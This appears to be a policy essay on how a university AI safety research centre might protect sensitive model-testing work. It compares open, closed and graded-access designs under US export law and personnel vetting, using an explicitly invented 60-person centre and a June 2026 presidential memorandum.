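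Splitting a centre between an open campus and a closed site works less well for AI safety research. A list of ways to defeat a chatbot's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish even if it isn't classified. An open campus can't easily hold such a list, but if it is kept at a closed site, most of the foreign researchers who could help fix the problem can't read it. Separation can also slow research, because testers at the closed site may learn things about AI models that their colleagues on campus never hear.

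### Grade access by the harm each post allows

A technology control plan can protect sensitive work inside an otherwise open centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Compliance Guidelines* list six elements, and the University of South Alabama's *Technology Control Plans (TCPs)* explains how a university can apply them to a single project to create a secure "bubble" around it.

**Management commitment.** The university states that it will follow export law and names the people responsible, such as the vice president for research, the export control officer and the project's leader. In practice one of them needs the power to stop work, because otherwise a professor with a deadline will be tempted to ignore the plan.

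Staff protect controlled work physically by locking rooms, using key cards and keeping screens out of sight. A shared laboratory is harder to secure. The university can partition the room, reserve certain hours for the controlled work, or decide not to do the work there. BIS also recommends recording each foreign visitor's name, nationality, employer and purpose, as well as whom they met and what they discussed.

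**Information security.** South Alabama tells researchers to encrypt controlled files, avoid ordinary cloud storage and keep the files on servers that only authorised people can reach. This restriction applies to IT staff too. Michigan State University also asks how a project will keep its conversations private. Just Security recommends logging all staff prompts to an internal AI model and all of its outputs. A model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, so a log of who opened each file would not record every disclosure.

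At a minimum, personnel screening means comparing names with the government's lists of restricted people and organisations. A centre with different levels of access adds deeper checks for some posts.

**Training.** At UMass Amherst, everyone on a controlled project must complete training, hear a briefing on the plan and sign it before work starts.

The University of South Alabama describes self-evaluation as an internal review by the project's leader and a formal audit, usually within a year. If someone discovers a possible violation, the university suspends access while it investigates. A centre with graded posts would also need to check whether people still do the jobs they were vetted for, because a student who helps with one sensitive test can end up running the next.

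Just Security proposes three levels of vetting, modelled on how the US government grades its own posts. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of the restricted lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons or cyber tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through full vetting, with a detailed questionnaire, an assessment of foreign influence and money troubles, and continued monitoring. The article is about AI companies, but its reasoning applies equally to a university centre.

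### An invented centre of 60 people

Suppose an American university runs a centre where most people do research for publication. A government agency also pays the centre to test companies' unreleased AI models, partly to check them for knowledge of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre has 60 staff and students, of whom 26 are "foreign persons" under export law, including eight Chinese citizens.

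| Post | People | Of whom foreign persons | What they can reach | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and students who publish all their work | 30 | 15 (6 Chinese) | Public models, the group's own code and drafts | List check |
| Administrators | 8 | 2 | Budgets, travel and recruitment | List check |
| Testers looking for ordinary faults | 10 | 5 (1 Chinese) | Answers from unreleased models | Review of foreign contacts |
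| Testers looking for cyber and weapons knowledge | 6 | 3 (1 Chinese) | Answers that export law may control | Review of foreign contacts, and a licence where the law requires it |
| Engineers who handle weights or switch off safeguards | 4 | 1 | The models themselves | Full vetting |
| System administrators | 2 | 0 | Everything on the servers, including the logs | Full vetting |

The centre would need only a list check for 38 people, a review of foreign contacts for 16 and full vetting for six. A Chinese doctoral student who studies how public models work would get the same check as an American doing the same work. An American system administrator with large debts would be examined much more closely than either of them. The level for administrative staff would depend on their duties, and one who handled the agency's secret plans would need more than a list check, as LASR's operations manager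 does.

The Chinese citizen who tests for weapons knowledge is the hardest case. Her review may find nothing wrong, but export law would still bar her from seeing some of the answers, so the centre would probably move her to other tests. Grading access makes nationality matter less, but it can't remove the distinction in export law.

Individual licences are manageable for a few people but would be a heavy burden for 26. For each person, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) ask for a passport, a visa, a control plan, a letter describing the exact work, and a CV that accounts for every gap in education and employment. BIS's policy is to approve an application when it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the university accepts the conditions. The university then normally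 reports back every year.

Grading also reduces false alarms, which outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. If the deeper checks wrongly flagged 5% of innocent people, the centre would flag about one innocent person if it closely examined 22 people, and about three if it examined all 60. With so few people flagged, someone can talk to each of them before the centre decides anything.

The design depends on assigning people to the right vetting level. Colleagues talk over lunch, share computers and help debug one another's code, so the 38 people with light checks may learn more than the plan assumes. Managers may also put too many posts in the higher levels, because they would be blamed more for a leak than for an unnecessary review. The centre should keep the sensitive tests under a separate contract, so that restrictions on the tests don't cast doubt on the exclusion for everyone else's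 research.

### Government help with vetting

A university can compare names with a list, but it has no good way to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached someone. The government sometimes can, and a memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026 offers some help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships within 120 days to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting."

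The offer is for "willing private-sector companies". Companies can decline it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. Universities appear only in the memorandum's opening section, which promises to work with academia so that national security agencies can find technical talent. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a university couldn't insist on similar treatment.

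A university may still be able to benefit. A company that lends the invented centre an unreleased model could ask the government to help vet the testers, since the partnership is meant to protect the company's technology. The wording doesn't clearly include or exclude this. The Pentagon could offer the same help to centres it funds, because nothing in the memorandum forbids it. A closed site such as Lincoln needs the help less, since its staff can already get clearances through its contract.

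Government help could also ease a legal problem. Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant must tell the applicant the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let them ask for a copy of the report. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said that companies may therefore avoid checking for foreign influence at all. If the government kept the sensitive information and gave the employer only a recommendation, the employer would have no such report to hand over.

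That solution shifts the burden to the applicant. Someone who loses a post because of a secret recommendation can't correct a mistaken identity or explain an old contact. Universities would have particular reason to hesitate, because a security agency would be influencing academic appointments, as MIT's committee feared sponsors would. They could limit the damage by using the agency's help only for the six posts that need full vetting, treating the result as advice, and asking for an independent official to hear appeals.

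### The same centre under each design

The invented centre would change in different ways depending on which design the university chose.

| Design | Protection | Recruitment | Publication | Fairness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Few lasting secrets to steal, but the centre gives up testing unreleased models | Open to everyone | Everything | Same rules for all | Lowest, apart from lost contracts |
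| Ban on Chinese citizens | Removes eight people whom Beijing might compel; adds no check on anyone else | Loses those eight and deters others | Mostly free, but the export exclusion may be in doubt | Worst; conduct makes no difference | Cheap to run, expensive to replace staff |
| Closed site for the 22 sensitive posts | Strongest for secret material | Nine foreign persons can't follow their jobs | Free on campus, restricted at the site | Clear rules that favour citizens | Highest, unless another body lends a site |
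| Graded access | Good if the centre grades posts correctly | Open, though at least one tester probably changes jobs | Free for 38 people, controlled for some of the rest | Mostly by post, with exceptions in export law | Moderate: 22 deeper checks, licences and audits |

Another letter like the one Anthropic received in June would badly disrupt graded access. The nine foreign persons in sensitive posts would immediately lose access to the models named in the letter, however thoroughly the centre had vetted them. A ban on Chinese citizens would not prevent this, because seven of the nine come from other countries. A closed site staffed by US persons would continue its tests, but foreign researchers on the campus would still lose the models as everyday tools. A centre that grades access could prepare by making sure at least one US person knows how to run each test.
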